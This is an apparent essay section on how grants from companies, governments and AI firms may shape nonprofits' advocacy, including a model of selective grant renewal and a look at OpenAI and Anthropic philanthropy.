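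The link between grants and shared comments was stronger for rules that attracted many comments, where companies presumably had more at stake. It seemed to be weaker for nonprofits that specialize in research or policy, though this difference was marginally significant at best. These nonprofits commented more than others in general. A weaker link among them would be reassuring, since they matter most to the oversight of AI.

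The study also provides little evidence about silence. A nonprofit that drops an objection to please its funder writes no comment, so the researchers have no text to compare. They considered whether some grants were hush money for experts, and they think the pattern of giving is evidence against this explanation of their results. But an organization that never mentions one awkward subject would be very hard to spot in such data.

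### Three companies and their grantees

Bertrand and colleagues also collected cases in which documents or journalists revealed more about the dealings between a company and its grantees. Three of these cases differ in how clearly the grantee knew what the company wanted.

The electricity company Florida Power and Light came close to dictating its grantee's position. It had given $225,000 to the Florida conference of the NAACP. Its donations doubled in 2014, while it was pressing state regulators to restrict rooftop solar power and weaken their energy efficiency goals. That year the conference filed comments supporting the company, taken word for word from its lobbying materials. The regulators cited these comments when they cut the goals by 90 percent. The organization's director later said the organization clearly had to support the utilities if it wanted the money.

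Peabody Coal often gave money to the NAACP's St. Louis branch until the branch criticized fossil fuels in comments to the Environmental Protection Agency. When the branch's president asked about a missing grant, Peabody's reply began, "We only give money to our friends". The branch had already spoken out, so losing the grant did not change its public position, but other grantees who heard about the reply could easily work out what would be safe to tell the agency. Dropping a critic also changes which organizations a company funds, and this can add up over many renewals.

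Coca-Cola's foundation gave $1 million, without conditions, to the national association of American pediatric dentists, and nobody seems to have asked for anything in return. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but around the time of the gift it began to describe the scientific evidence as "unclear". Of the three cases, this is the closest to a funder that never states its interests. It is also the hardest to interpret, because we can't tell from a single change of wording whether the dentists guessed what would please Coca-Cola, came to see the company more kindly, or honestly changed their reading of the research.

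These cases show that grants can change what an organization says, with or without instructions from the donor. They cannot show how often this happens, because they came to light through court cases, leaks and reporters, who had little reason to write about grantees that kept criticizing their donors.

### Government money and advocacy

Researchers have studied the effect of government funding on advocacy far more often than the effect of company grants. The results, at least in the United States, mostly contradict many researchers' expectation that nonprofits would be reluctant to criticize a government that funds them.

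*Fear the Government?* (Lu, 2016) combined 218 results from 38 earlier studies and found that nonprofits with more government funding engaged in slightly more policy advocacy. That may be because many of the nonprofits that win grants are better organized, and so also better at advocacy. But if government money strongly suppressed advocacy in general, the average across so many studies would probably not be positive.

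In *How Revenue Sources Impact Nonprofit Advocacy*, Kim, Macindoe and Faulk (2025) looked separately at 19 ways nonprofits engage with policy and sorted them into partnership with the government, contributions that supplement its work, and adversarial attempts to influence it. Nonprofits that got a larger share of their income from government did more of all three. The adversarial result is the most surprising, because a nonprofit afraid of losing its grant would presumably avoid confrontation first.

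They also found that whether a nonprofit had access to government funding mattered more for its advocacy than how heavily it relied on that funding. This fits poorly with the simplest version of resource dependence theory, in which a funder's influence grows with reliance. A nonprofit may meet officials and learn how policy is made through its first grant, and further money may add little to this. The pattern may not hold for every kind of nonprofit. Independent Sector's *Unlocking the impact of funding on nonprofit advocacy* summarizes a study that also covered 19 forms of engagement. In that study, government funding was associated with more advocacy among nonprofits that provide human services, but not among others.

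Studies that follow the same organizations over time would be more convincing, but there are few of them. Chaves, Stephens and Galaskiewicz (2004) followed nonprofits in Minneapolis and St. Paul over several years and also used a national sample of religious congregations. Other researchers count their study among those in which government funding did not reduce political activity.

The main contrary result comes from Europe. In *Does government funding depoliticize non-governmental organizations?*, Bloodgood and Tremblay-Boire (2016) studied nonprofits on the European Union's register of organizations that want to influence its policies. Those that got a larger share of their budget from government spent a smaller share on lobbying. Their model predicts that a nonprofit with no government money would spend 36.4 percent of its budget on lobbying, compared with 26.7 percent for an otherwise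 similar one funded entirely by government. These shares are high because the register attracts organizations that care about advocacy.

Funding from national governments was associated with less lobbying, while funding from the European Union had no clear effect. Bloodgood and Tremblay-Boire suggest that national governments would rather not have critics, while the European Union needs outside groups for their expertise and to make it seem closer to citizens. Another possible explanation is that the register counts only money spent on influencing the European Union, so it would miss the lobbying of a nonprofit that depends on French government grants and lobbies in Paris.

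Bloodgood and Tremblay-Boire also tried to determine whether grant-funded nonprofits lobby less because they fear losing their grants or because the most outspoken groups refuse government money to begin with. If outspoken groups were refusing the money, they reasoned, an organization's field should matter a great deal, because environmental and human rights groups are known for guarding their independence. Field mattered less than funding, so the researchers concluded that fear was the better explanation.

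This test is much weaker than comparing each pair with itself over time, because two environmental groups can differ both in how outspoken they are and in whose money they accept. The data also come from a single point in time, so they cannot show whether any nonprofit lobbied less after its government funding grew.

Even in this study, two-thirds of the nonprofits that received government money still reported spending something on lobbying. Using the same register, Bloodgood and Tremblay-Boire found a negative link, no link or a weakly positive link between government money and lobbying, depending on whether they used amounts or shares of budgets and whether the money was national or European. They think such differences explain much of the disagreement among earlier studies.

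### How advocacy can grow and still become tamer

Some of the disagreement also disappears if we distinguish how much advocacy an organization does, how confrontational that advocacy is, and what it asks for. Suppose a charity for homeless people has no policy staff and pickets city hall once a year to demand rent control. Then the city gives it a grant, and it hires a policy officer, who meets officials every month and comments on a dozen proposals. The pickets stop, and most of the comments ask for more money for shelters.

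A researcher who counted activities would find that the grant had greatly increased the charity's advocacy, while one who counted protests would find that the grant had ended it. Neither would notice that the charity no longer mentions rent control. This kind of change may be common, since Bloodgood and Tremblay-Boire cite Mosley's argument that nonprofits with more government funding increasingly advocate to secure that funding rather than to change policy. The agency that pays for the shelters may welcome such advocacy because it helps protect the agency's own budget.

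Some evidence suggests that government funding makes nonprofits' tactics more cooperative. For *Advocacy on a Tightrope*, Carré, Oosterlynck and colleagues surveyed nonprofits in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. These nonprofits used cooperative tactics, such as working with officials, more often than confrontational ones, and public funding helped to explain which tactics they chose. Earlier research cited in the paper also found that nonprofits that depend more on public money tend to rely more on cooperation.

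A nonprofit may cooperate instead of protesting because officials have started to listen. It is more worrying if the nonprofit keeps its criticism to itself. Suykens, Hvenmark and colleagues surveyed 779 nonprofits in three welfare states for *Trading Voice for Viability?* (2025). Nonprofits held back more criticism of the government that funded them when they faced more competition for resources, were judged by measurable outputs, or recruited more business-like staff. The last two conditions applied to Benefit Watch, whose forms counted tests and whose new hires preferred cooperation. As with most surveys, it is hard to tell whether the staff made the nonprofits cautious or cautious nonprofits hired such staff.

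*Biting the Hand that Feeds You?* (Cameron, Dicks and Swiss, 2025) used Canadian tax records from 2003 to 2017 to study the "political activities" that charities reported. Charities with federal funding were more likely to report such activities than charities without it, although only up to a point, and the pattern varied with the size of the charity. The records cover public calls to action, which one would expect a grantee worried about its funding to give up.

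Findings about government grants may also not fully apply to grants from a company or an AI system. A government is a target of advocacy as well as a funder, and its many parts disagree. A housing charity can please the agency that funds it by criticizing the finance ministry. A funder with one narrow interest has less reason to care how much or how politely a grantee speaks, as long as the grantee helps with that interest. In most of these studies, a grantee that doubled its advocacy but dropped the one subject that bothered its funder would look more politically active.

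### Patient groups and drug companies

Patient groups are a better test of whether grants change what organizations say about a funder's particular interests. They represent people with one disease or several related ones, and they often take money from companies that sell drugs for those diseases. Public bodies also ask for their opinions on the same drugs.

*Association between commercial funding of Canadian patient groups and their views* (Lexchin, 2019) examined patient groups' submissions to Canadian agencies that were considering whether public drug plans should pay for a drug. Groups had to declare their ties to drug companies, and did so in 87 percent of submissions. Before learning of these ties, Lexchin and a retired family doctor judged whether each submission was positive, neutral or negative about the drug.

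| Declared ties | Submissions | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the drug's maker | 216 | 191 (88%) | 23 | 2 |
| With other drug companies only | 29 | 29 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| None | 23 | 22 (96%) | 1 | 0 |

Groups funded by the drug's maker were slightly less positive than the others, but the differences could easily be due to chance. This is only weak evidence against an influence effect, because nearly all the groups without ties to the company were positive too, and funding could hardly have increased support. Patients with a serious disease usually want another treatment and want someone else to pay for it, which is also in the company's interest.

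A declared tie also shows little about how much a group depends on company money. Only a few groups reported what share of their budget came from companies. The share was 36 percent for Myeloma Canada but less than 2 percent for the Multiple Sclerosis Society of Canada. *Patient organizations involvement in healthcare*, a review of research on these groups, reports that most do not depend financially on industry, though a British study found a few that do. If only dependent groups adapt to their funders, a study that compares all groups that have ties with all groups that don't could easily miss the effect.

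Lexchin's data include one type of drug on which companies' interests are divided, the subsequent entry biologic, which is a close copy of a complex drug and competes with the original. A group funded by the original's maker might therefore be less supportive of the copy. Lexchin could classify 20 submissions about such copies. Of the 18 from groups funded by the original's maker, 3 were positive, as were both submissions from groups without that funding.

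This is consistent with influence but is very weak evidence of it. Lexchin saw no clear pattern, and 2 submissions are far too few to compare with 18. Patients who were doing well on the original drug may also have worried about having to switch to the copy, regardless of who funded their group.

*Commercial influences on patient and public involvement* cites a systematic review that found four studies of patient organizations' positions on highly controversial issues. In these studies, groups with industry funding generally supported their sponsors' interests. But according to the article, companies are also more likely to fund groups that fit their priorities and products, so the agreement could come largely from companies choosing groups that already agreed with them.

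To tell the two apart, researchers could look for funders whose interests changed after they chose their grantees. Suppose a company that sells an arthritis drug has funded an arthritis group for ten years, and then buys a firm that makes cheap copies of other companies' arthritis drugs. The company could not have chosen the group for its views on copies, because it had no stake in them at the time. If the group then becomes more supportive of copies, while similar groups with other funders do not, selection would be a poor explanation.

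## How choosing whom to fund builds a set of allies

A funder can surround itself with organizations that agree with it even if no grantee ever changes its mind. It only has to renew grants a little more often for groups it likes. Researchers who want to know whether money changes what organizations say try to remove this selection effect from their results. But a funder that wants to defeat a law gets much the same help from an institute that always opposed the law as from one that began opposing it after getting a grant.

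### A small preference, repeated every year

Suppose an AI funder has 100 grantees. Fifty support one of the funder's interests, such as defeating a law on audits of AI models, and fifty oppose it. None ever changes sides. Each year the funder renews 90 percent of the supporters and 70 percent of the opponents. It fills the vacancies with equal numbers from each side, so it shows no preference among newcomers.

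In the first year the funder drops 5 friendly groups and 15 opposing ones, and adds 10 of each. It now has 55 friendly grantees and 45 opposing ones. If F is the friendly share this year and F′ is the share next year, then:

F′ = 0.9F + 0.5 × [0.1F + 0.3(1 − F)] = 0.8F + 0.15

The term 0.9F stands for the friendly groups that keep their grants. The square bracket is the share of places that open up, and half of those places go to friendly newcomers.

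The friendly share rises quickly at first and settles at 75 percent. By then the funder drops and adds an average of 7.5 groups of each kind a year, so the balance stays the same. The table compares this funder with one that has half the preference and renews 85 percent of friendly groups and 75 percent of opposing ones.

| Year | Friendly share, renewing 90% and 70% | Friendly share, renewing 85% and 75% |
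|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 59% | 54.5% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| 10 | 72.3% | 61.2% |
| Long run | 75% | 62.5% |

Here, halving the gap between the renewal rates halves the effect. In the long run, though, the share of friendly groups depends on the ratio of the refusal rates. A funder that renews 90 percent of friendly groups and 80 percent of opposing ones refuses opposing groups twice as often, so two-thirds of its grantees end up friendly. A funder that refuses opposing groups three times as often will eventually have three friendly grantees for every opposing one, even if it refuses almost nobody. With renewal rates of 99 and 97 percent, the friendly share still approaches 75 percent, but it takes about 34 years to get halfway there, compared with about three years at 90 and 70 percent.

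Small preferences are also hard to see. In its first year, the funder that renews 85 percent of friendly groups and 75 percent of opposing ones refuses seven or eight friendly groups and twelve or thirteen opposing ones. That difference could easily be luck, and each refusal may have a sensible reason.

Friendly groups also keep their grants for longer. With annual renewal rates of 90 percent for friendly groups and 70 percent for opposing ones, a friendly group stays for ten years on average and an opposing one for a little over three. So the grantees with the most time to grow dependent and learn what pleases the funder are mostly ones that agreed with it from the start. Any influence the grants have on them adds to the effect of this selection.

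The assumption about newcomers may understate the funder's effect. If opposing groups hear about the refusals and stop applying, so that 60 percent of newcomers are friendly, the long-run share of friendly groups rises to almost 82 percent. But a real funder would sometimes misjudge which groups are friendly, which would shrink the gap.

An ally can be expected to take the funder's side on new questions, so agreeing on one question doesn't make a group an ally. Suppose that on a new question, 80 percent of the groups that opposed the audit law side with the funder, compared with 40 percent of those that supported it. If the funder's grantees were evenly split on the law, 60 percent of them would side with it. If years of selection had raised the share of opponents to three quarters, 70 percent would. The gain is modest, but the funder can also consider grantees' positions on the new question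 at each later renewal. Eventually, most of the groups it kept would be ones that tend to agree with it on any question.

### Where the refused groups go

The effect on the rest of the sector depends on whether refused groups can find other funding. Suppose the 100 grantees belong to a sector of 1,000 similar organizations, half of them friendly to the funder's interest, and every group that loses its grant finds another funder. Once 75 percent of the grantees are friendly, the funder supports 75 of the sector's friendly groups, and the other 425 operate without its money. The sector still has 500 friendly groups and 500 opposing ones, because the funder has only changed which groups it supports.

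An official might still hear a different balance of opinion, because groups with grants can afford to say more, as the study of company grants by Bertrand and colleagues suggests. If each of the 100 grantees publishes five reports a year and each of the other 900 groups publishes one, then 800 of the 1,400 reports, or 57 percent, come from friendly groups, even though no group has closed or changed its views.

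If the groups a funder refuses close, the makeup of the whole sector changes. Suppose new groups replace them, half friendly and half opposing, and the funder chooses its new grantees from these. The friendly share of the sector ends up at 52.5 percent if the funder supports a tenth of the sector, 62.5 percent if it supports half, and 75 percent if it supports every group. The same preference at renewal can therefore be harmless or serious, depending on how much of the sector's money one funder controls.

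### How selective funding can mislead honest researchers

Selection can also change the conclusions of people who take no money from the funder. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) show how this can happen in a community where every researcher wants the truth.

One example is a class of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, which doctors hoped would prevent heart attacks. Cardiologists disagreed about how to test them. Some checked whether a drug made the heartbeat regular, which took days or weeks. Others counted deaths, which took years and cost far more. Drug companies funded the researchers who checked heartbeats, a method that made the drugs look good. With this money, those researchers published many papers, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. Their method gradually became the standard, even among researchers without company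 funding. A large trial eventually showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By then the drugs had killed an estimated tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

The companies do not seem to have changed what these researchers thought. Joel Morganroth, one of the most influential, recommended the same method before and after he began working with industry. Robert Winkle started out just as enthusiastic and also had company funding, but he found a potentially deadly side effect and began to test the drugs more rigorously. The companies cancelled his contracts rather than argue with him.

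Holman and Bruner then built a computer model to check that selection alone could produce this result. It has 20 researchers and two options, giving patients a drug or leaving them alone, and leaving them alone is in fact better. The researchers' methods differ, so some are more likely than others to record the drug as a success. The model repeats these steps many times:

1. Each researcher tests whichever option she thinks is better, and then updates her beliefs using her own results and those of her contacts.
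2. A company pays for extra trials by researchers whose methods make the drug look better than it is by some minimum amount.
3. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone already there. The more trials a researcher runs, the more likely the newcomer is to copy her.

If only two researchers remained and each ran 75 trials, a newcomer would be equally likely to copy either. If the company pays one of them to run 100 more, the newcomer has a 70 percent chance (175 out of 250) of copying her. Her results also make up 70 percent of the evidence everyone sees. The money has no other effect, because the researchers in the model ignore who funds them.

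In this model, company funding made the community noticeably less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding made this worse. The funding had no effect when all the researchers used the same method, because the company then had no reason to prefer any of them. A variety of methods gave the company something to choose from, although philosophers of science usually regard such variety as a protection against bias.

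When Holman and Bruner added to their model an independent public funder that supported the most productive researchers, the community did even worse, because company money had made some of those researchers productive. The public funder helped only if it ignored company-funded trials when it judged productivity. An honest foundation could make the same mistake by choosing policy institutes with many publications and a record of advising legislators, since these will tend to be institutes that another funder has already built up.

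An obvious objection to this model is that it assumes the company knows from the start how each researcher's method will turn out. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) removes this assumption. Its simulated company starts out knowing nothing about 100 researchers, tries funding some of them, and becomes more likely to fund those whose results it likes. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto were surprised that the company could still pull the community away from the truth, though this was harder when a second funder gave out money at random. But only funded researchers produce results in this simulation, so a company with no rival pays for all the research, whereas in most fields it would pay for much less.

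Neither model can show how often selection misleads a real field. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto cite reviews of drug trials that found company-funded studies favor their sponsors more often than independent studies do, even though they score at least as well on the usual checks of study quality. Selection would produce this pattern, but so would comparing a new drug with a badly chosen alternative or leaving bad results unpublished. In the case of the heart drugs, the companies had chosen researchers who favored a convenient method, but those researchers still cared whether the drugs worked. Researchers with industry funding played leading roles in the trial that exposed the danger.

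Policy institutes also differ in their methods. One might judge an audit law by what it costs developers, which it can estimate in a few weeks, while another might wait years to see whether audits prevent harm. A funder that dislikes the law could fund only the cost estimates. Unlike the cardiologists, the institutes may never get a decisive trial.

### Have funders reshaped whole movements?

Historians and sociologists have asked whether funders changed the direction of social movements. Some, like Jenkins and Eckert, describe channeling, in which money helps certain kinds of groups and tactics grow faster than others. Megan Ming Francis, the political scientist who wrote *The Price of Civil Rights*, uses "movement capture" for a stronger claim, that funders use their financial power to shape a vulnerable organization's agenda. Channeling can happen just through the choice of whom to fund,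 without the influence over an organization that capture requires.

In *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, Haines used records of outside funding to argue that radicals increased funding for moderates. The sources he examined included individuals, churches, labor unions, foundations and corporations, according to Morgan's *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (1990). Haines could observe who gave money and when, but he had to infer why. He thought radicals made moderates look more attractive to donors.

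The moderates' own successes might also have brought in money, or the movement as a whole may have become too big for donors to ignore. An essay on the legal blog Balkinization (2025) argues that pressure from ordinary people shaped public opinion and changed the incentives of presidents and members of Congress. That pressure could also have changed the incentives of foundations. If Haines is right, though, the groups a funder refuses can make its chosen groups more valuable, because officials would rather deal with a moderate when the alternative is a radical.

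The Garland Fund's support for the NAACP is better documented, and it began almost entirely as a choice of whom to fund. Charles Garland, who gave the fund an inheritance he did not want, told its directors in 1922 not to control any group's policy by setting conditions. In the first round, they approved 49 of 320 applications, including one from the NAACP for its campaign to get an anti-lynching bill through Congress.

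In May 1929 the directors stopped accepting applications and began to design projects themselves. James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP and sat on the fund's board, had given the fund five recommendations in 1924, with the campaign against lynching first and fairer funding for Black schools last. But in 1929 a board committee proposed a plan that set aside only $10,000 of about $300,000 for work against lynching. In 1930 the board voted six to five for a plan that offered $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, railroad cars, juries and housing, and nothing for work against lynching.

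Francis found letters in which Walter White of the NAACP put off drafting this plan and complained that the fund's treasurer had not made clear what he wanted. White then sent a draft along the lines the treasurer had suggested, adding that he had "no pride of authorship". Francis also found that racial violence was the most common topic in the NAACP's board minutes every year from 1911 to 1931, and that education then replaced it. She infers from this evidence that the fund captured the NAACP's agenda.

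The legal historian John Fabian Witt disagrees. *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund* (Ernst, 2020) summarizes his published exchange with Francis, in which he argues that the NAACP's leaders quietly turned the fund's money toward an agenda they already had. *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)* (Witt, 2025) adds that Johnson, White and other Black leaders deliberately tied their cause to the interests of white workers because they needed allies in a country that was almost 90 percent white. On this view, the school lawsuits were part of the plan, since education and legal protection would help Black workers organize.

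In Emerson's terms, the Garland Fund had a large power advantage over the NAACP, even though the small size of its grant seems at first to favor Witt's side. The stock market crash shrank the fund, and *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* (Witt, 2022) reports that the NAACP finally got barely $30,000 for the lawsuits, about 3 percent of what the fund spent in its lifetime. But no foundation had supported the NAACP before the Garland Fund did, and in 1924 the NAACP's legal defense fund held just over $1,000.

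The letters are strong evidence that the fund shaped the 1930 proposal, but weaker evidence about the next quarter-century of the campaign. The minutes don't settle the matter either, because a board running school lawsuits will naturally spend more time discussing schools. The NAACP may also have had its own reason to move on from lynching. Witt reports that its leaders believed their newspaper advertisements, which the fund had paid for, sharply reduced lynchings in the mid-1920s.

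The Garland Fund's other grants show how little a funder can achieve by choosing allies. Its directors cared most about organized labor. They spent more than a quarter of the money on periodicals and publishing, much of it for labor and the left, and another fifth on workers' education. They gave $55,000 to a socialist newspaper that closed within months and made large loans for strikes that failed. Union membership fell by a fifth in the early 1920s and kept falling for a decade. The fund had chosen plenty of allies, but it was much too small to decide which labor groups survived. Its fortune never quite reached $2 million, while the Rockefeller foundations had already given away $575 million.

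Foundations can also build a field of organizations from scratch. In a 2007 article, *How Foundations Shape Social Movements*, the sociologist Tim Bartley described how a group of American foundations coordinated their grants for forest certification in the 1990s. Under certification, inspectors check how a forest is managed, and sellers can then label its wood as sustainable. The foundations funded both certification itself and environmental groups that pressed retailers to buy certified wood.

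Bartley documented the grants and the coordination between foundations, but he inferred that the money drew environmental groups, including some that preferred protest, into a market-based project. These groups also had their own reasons to try certification, because boycotts of tropical timber had disappointed many of them and governments had failed to agree on a binding forest treaty in 1992. The foundations may mainly have sped up a change that was already under way. Even so, a funder that helps create a field influences which organizations exist, so it has less need to choose allies among them later.

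### Is it wrong to fund your friends?

Every funder backs groups it agrees with. A foundation that wants to abolish the death penalty gives to abolitionists, and nobody expects it to give equally to supporters of executions. The grantees don't have to lie or give anything up, and people who disagree can fund the other side. If choosing grantees by their views were wrong in itself, almost all giving to causes would be wrong.

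A funder is harder to defend when it selects grantees on something unrelated to the grant's purpose. An abolitionist group gets its grant because it opposes executions. But if an AI funder gives to food banks and drops those that support the audit law, it is using money for meals to influence a debate about AI. The food banks may not realize this, since they didn't apply to take part in that debate. The public also loses if the funder drops a well-run food bank and keeps a worse one.

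Selection does more harm when it is hidden, because people treat agreement among separate organizations as evidence. Suppose five policy institutes testify against the audit law. A legislator may reason that five groups of experts examined the law independently and all found it flawed. If she learned that one funder supported all five, she would probably give their agreement less weight. To judge it properly, she would need to know more, such as how many other institutes the funder had supported and then dropped, which a list of current grants would not show.

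Each of the five could truthfully say that money had never affected its views. The usual advice on taking company money deals with that kind of influence, so it helps little here. Holman and Bruner discuss advice that researchers should protect whistleblowers, secure the freedom to publish and find a variety of funders. They argue that following it perfectly would not have prevented the heart drug disaster, because there was no misconduct for a whistleblower to report.

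When one funder supplies most of a field's money, its refusals also help decide which views have an organization behind them, because the groups it turns down have few other places to apply. If it supplied only a tenth of the money, those groups could look elsewhere. Openness does not solve this problem, since everyone may know about it and still be unable to do much.

Several funders with similar preferences can have the same effect as one dominant funder. An essay in HistPhil's *Radical Fund Book Forum* (2026) describes a set of philanthropic methods that favors incremental change, technical expertise and persuading elites. One foundation after another could refuse a group that prefers mass protest, even if none of them meant to silence it.

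A rival funder with the opposite preference could restore the balance. If it supported another 100 groups, 25 friendly and 75 opposing, the two portfolios together would be evenly split. But somebody has to care enough about the question to pay for the other side, and far fewer rich people have any opinion about how outsiders should audit AI models than the many who have strong opinions about the death penalty.

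## What grants from AI companies show so far

Few rich people have strong opinions about how outsiders should audit AI models, but the founders of AI companies are among those who do. These founders and their companies are becoming some of the world's largest donors. *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (De Vynck and Tiku, 2026) puts the pledges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk at about $300 billion, more than three times the size of the Gates Foundation. These donors are the closest existing case to an AI funder. People still choose the grantees, but the donors have a stake in how governments regulate AI, and some grantees could influence that regulation.

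### The main programmes

The OpenAI Foundation has put $50 million into each of two rounds of its People-First AI Fund, which supports community services, arts organizations and local news. Grantees can use any company's AI products, or none. Only a small number of the grantees in the 2026 round had received money from the fund before.

The foundation is a nonprofit, but Olson reports that it owns 26 percent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion, and can appoint the company's board. A new law that cut OpenAI's value by 1 percent would cost the foundation $1.3 billion, or 26 times what the fund gave away in 2026.

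*How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (Tofel, 2026) describes OpenAI as also the leading corporate supporter of American journalism. Tofel, who used to run the business side of ProPublica, counts $25 million in cash to newsrooms over the last few years, far more than Microsoft or Google has given. Some came from the People-First AI Fund, and some through two intermediaries, the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute. In September 2026 OpenAI promised another $10 million for Lenfest's newsroom AI fellowships. *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that half of this is cash and half is credit for OpenAI's products, and that OpenAI is the only funder of the new round.

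Anthropic supports nonprofits mainly with staff and software. It has committed $150 million to Claude Corps, which pays 1,000 people early in their careers $85,000 each to work in nonprofits for a year. According to Anthropic's *Prospective Fellows*, about 100 will start in October 2026, 300 more in March 2027 and 600 in August. Anthropic also sells its AI model, Claude, to nonprofits at a discount. *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares* (Gamboa, 2026) reports that 25,000 nonprofits use this offer, most of them with fewer than ten staff.

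A much larger source of money may follow. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 percent of the company's shares to a new fund, if its stockholders approve. *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* (Pillai, 2026) values these shares at $48 billion. The board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises 50 percent above a baseline. If the baseline were $1 trillion, growth to $1.5 trillion could raise the value of the fund's stake from $50 billion to $105 billion.

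Anthropic would own the fund outright, and none of the fund's shares could pay for lobbying or political giving. This rule does not cover the company's other money. Anthropic has donated to the advocacy group Public First Action, and describes the gift as a way to draw attention to the debate over AI policy. The rule also would not obviously prevent grants to newsrooms or policy institutes. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) points out that Anthropic announced the fund before it was decided who would choose the beneficiaries and how openly they would do so.

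### What grantees would lose

The average grant in the OpenAI Foundation's latest round was a little over $300,000. That would be about half the budget of a community group that spends $600,000 a year, but a very small share of a large museum's budget. Since the fund has renewed few grants so far, a sensible grantee would not hire permanent staff with the money. The grants are also unrestricted, so the foundation has little control over the money after paying it out. A grantee's main reason to please the foundation is the hope of another grant.

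These gifts matter more because other funding has become scarcer. Varela notes that nonprofits are struggling to meet growing needs after the closure of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, and other funding cuts.

| Gift | What a grantee receives | What it loses when the gift ends |
|---|---|---|
| People-First AI Fund | Unrestricted cash | The cash |
| Lenfest fellowships | AI specialists and credit for OpenAI's products | Money for the specialists, and free use of the products |
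| Claude Corps | Up to four fellows, some free use of Claude and $10,000 | The fellows and the free use, but not the tools they built |
| Claude for Nonprofits | A discount | The discount |

Claude Corps is the most unusual of these, because so little of it is cash. According to Anthropic's *Program overview*, a nonprofit with two fellows receives $170,000 in salaries, up to $5,000 in access to Claude, and a $10,000 grant. Only about 5 percent of the total is money the nonprofit can spend. Its permanent staff keep their jobs when the fellowship year ends, whereas several might lose theirs if a cash grant of the same size ended. But a nonprofit with eight permanent employees would still lose two of the ten people in its office.

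The work fellows leave behind could keep hosts dependent after the fellowship ends. The host owns any tools the fellows build and has to maintain them. CodePath, the nonprofit that employs the fellows, asks them in its job advertisement to build with Claude, teach their colleagues to do the same, and leave something that keeps running. Hosts must already be Claude for Nonprofits customers to take part.

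Montgomery County Food Bank in Texas already uses Claude to schedule food deliveries and keep in touch with donors. Its chief executive, Scott Burns, told Gamboa that he wants two fellows to work on the food bank's outdated inventory system and volunteer scheduling. If the new inventory system used Claude to read every delivery note, the food bank would have to pay for this once its free credits ran out. If the price then went up, it would have to pay more or switch.

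Switching to another company's model may not be very hard. The food bank owns the code, and AI coding agents can now adapt a small system quickly, though retraining staff and volunteers would probably take longer. Being a customer also doesn't make an organization an ally. Plenty of nonprofits depend on Microsoft's software every day and feel no need to defend Microsoft. If Anthropic gives the same discount to every nonprofit that qualifies, it has little power over any one of them, just as an electricity company has little power over a customer it can't refuse to supply.

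Places in Claude Corps are different, because Anthropic decides which nonprofits get them. It looks above all for "genuine enthusiasm to participate", and also considers whether a nonprofit clearly wants to use AI. This is reasonable, since a fellow would achieve little in an office that didn't want one. But it means the nonprofits that gain trained staff and contacts at Anthropic will mostly be ones that already liked AI. They would also be the obvious choice for a legislator who later wants to hear from charities with experience of AI.

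Hosts also meet online every quarter, and each sends a representative to two week-long gatherings with its fellows. Koch and colleagues found that nonprofits' missions tended to become more like those of other nonprofits in their networks, so these meetings could influence hosts more than the $10,000 does.

### Goodwill without any change in the grantee

Many critics of AI companies' giving worry more about the public than about the grantees. Pillai calls the giving a form of reputation management by companies that expect to put many people out of work. In Gamboa's *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (2026), Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research organization, says that "the fox can't guard the henhouse". She thinks the public should decide, through regulation, what AI companies owe society.

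Anthropic responds that helping nonprofits is part of its mission. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a public purpose. Its president, Daniela Amodei, says this status helps outsiders understand the company's intentions and hold it accountable. DeVaan replies that the status guarantees little without better regulation. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed Anthropic's planned fund but said he would not get too excited before seeing what it does.

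If Pillai is right, the companies can benefit even if no grantee changes its mind. Burns told a national news agency that Claude saves his food bank money, which lets it feed more people. This is probably true, and he has good reason to say it. Such praise makes Anthropic look good, but it is very different from testifying against an audit law.

### Newsrooms that report on their funder

Newsrooms are a better place to look for lost independence, because covering AI companies is part of their job. Tofel thinks OpenAI sees its support for news largely as marketing that might also weaken demands for regulation. He points out that the money may matter a lot to newsrooms but matters little to OpenAI, which spent about as much trying to influence one congressional primary in Manhattan as it has given newsrooms through Lenfest. In Emerson's terms, OpenAI has a large power advantage. Publishers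 are also suing AI companies, which they accuse of using their work without paying.

Tofel expects the money to stop eventually, because technology companies have stopped funding news before. Facebook was a major funder, then stopped and later restricted the flow of news to its users. Google largely stopped too, Tofel believes because publishers were not grateful enough and supported regulation, especially in Canada. If he is right about Google, newsrooms that take OpenAI's money have a fair idea of what might lose them the next grant, although OpenAI has not threatened anyone.

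He still does not want newsrooms to refuse the money. He argues that judging donors by their politics or business practices would raise doubts about whether a newsroom could cover the donors it had turned down. He has often seen editors resist pressure from funders and trusts them to do so again, but he thinks a larger gift makes criticism harder.

Some of the best evidence against the worry that grants create allies comes from a former grantee, Ben Werdmuller, who hired two AI fellows through Lenfest's programme as ProPublica's senior director of technology. In *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding*, Werdmuller (2026) calls himself "very far from being an AI fanboy" and says he never felt he had to give up his newsroom's careful approach to AI. He has since left ProPublica, so he has less reason than most grantees to flatter the funder. But a national investigative newsroom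 is one of the least likely places for a fellowship to buy silence, and a small local newsroom with few other donors would be a harder test.

Tofel's article is a small piece of evidence. He occasionally consults for the American Journalism Project and Lenfest, so some of his clients' money comes from OpenAI, but he still criticized the company harshly.

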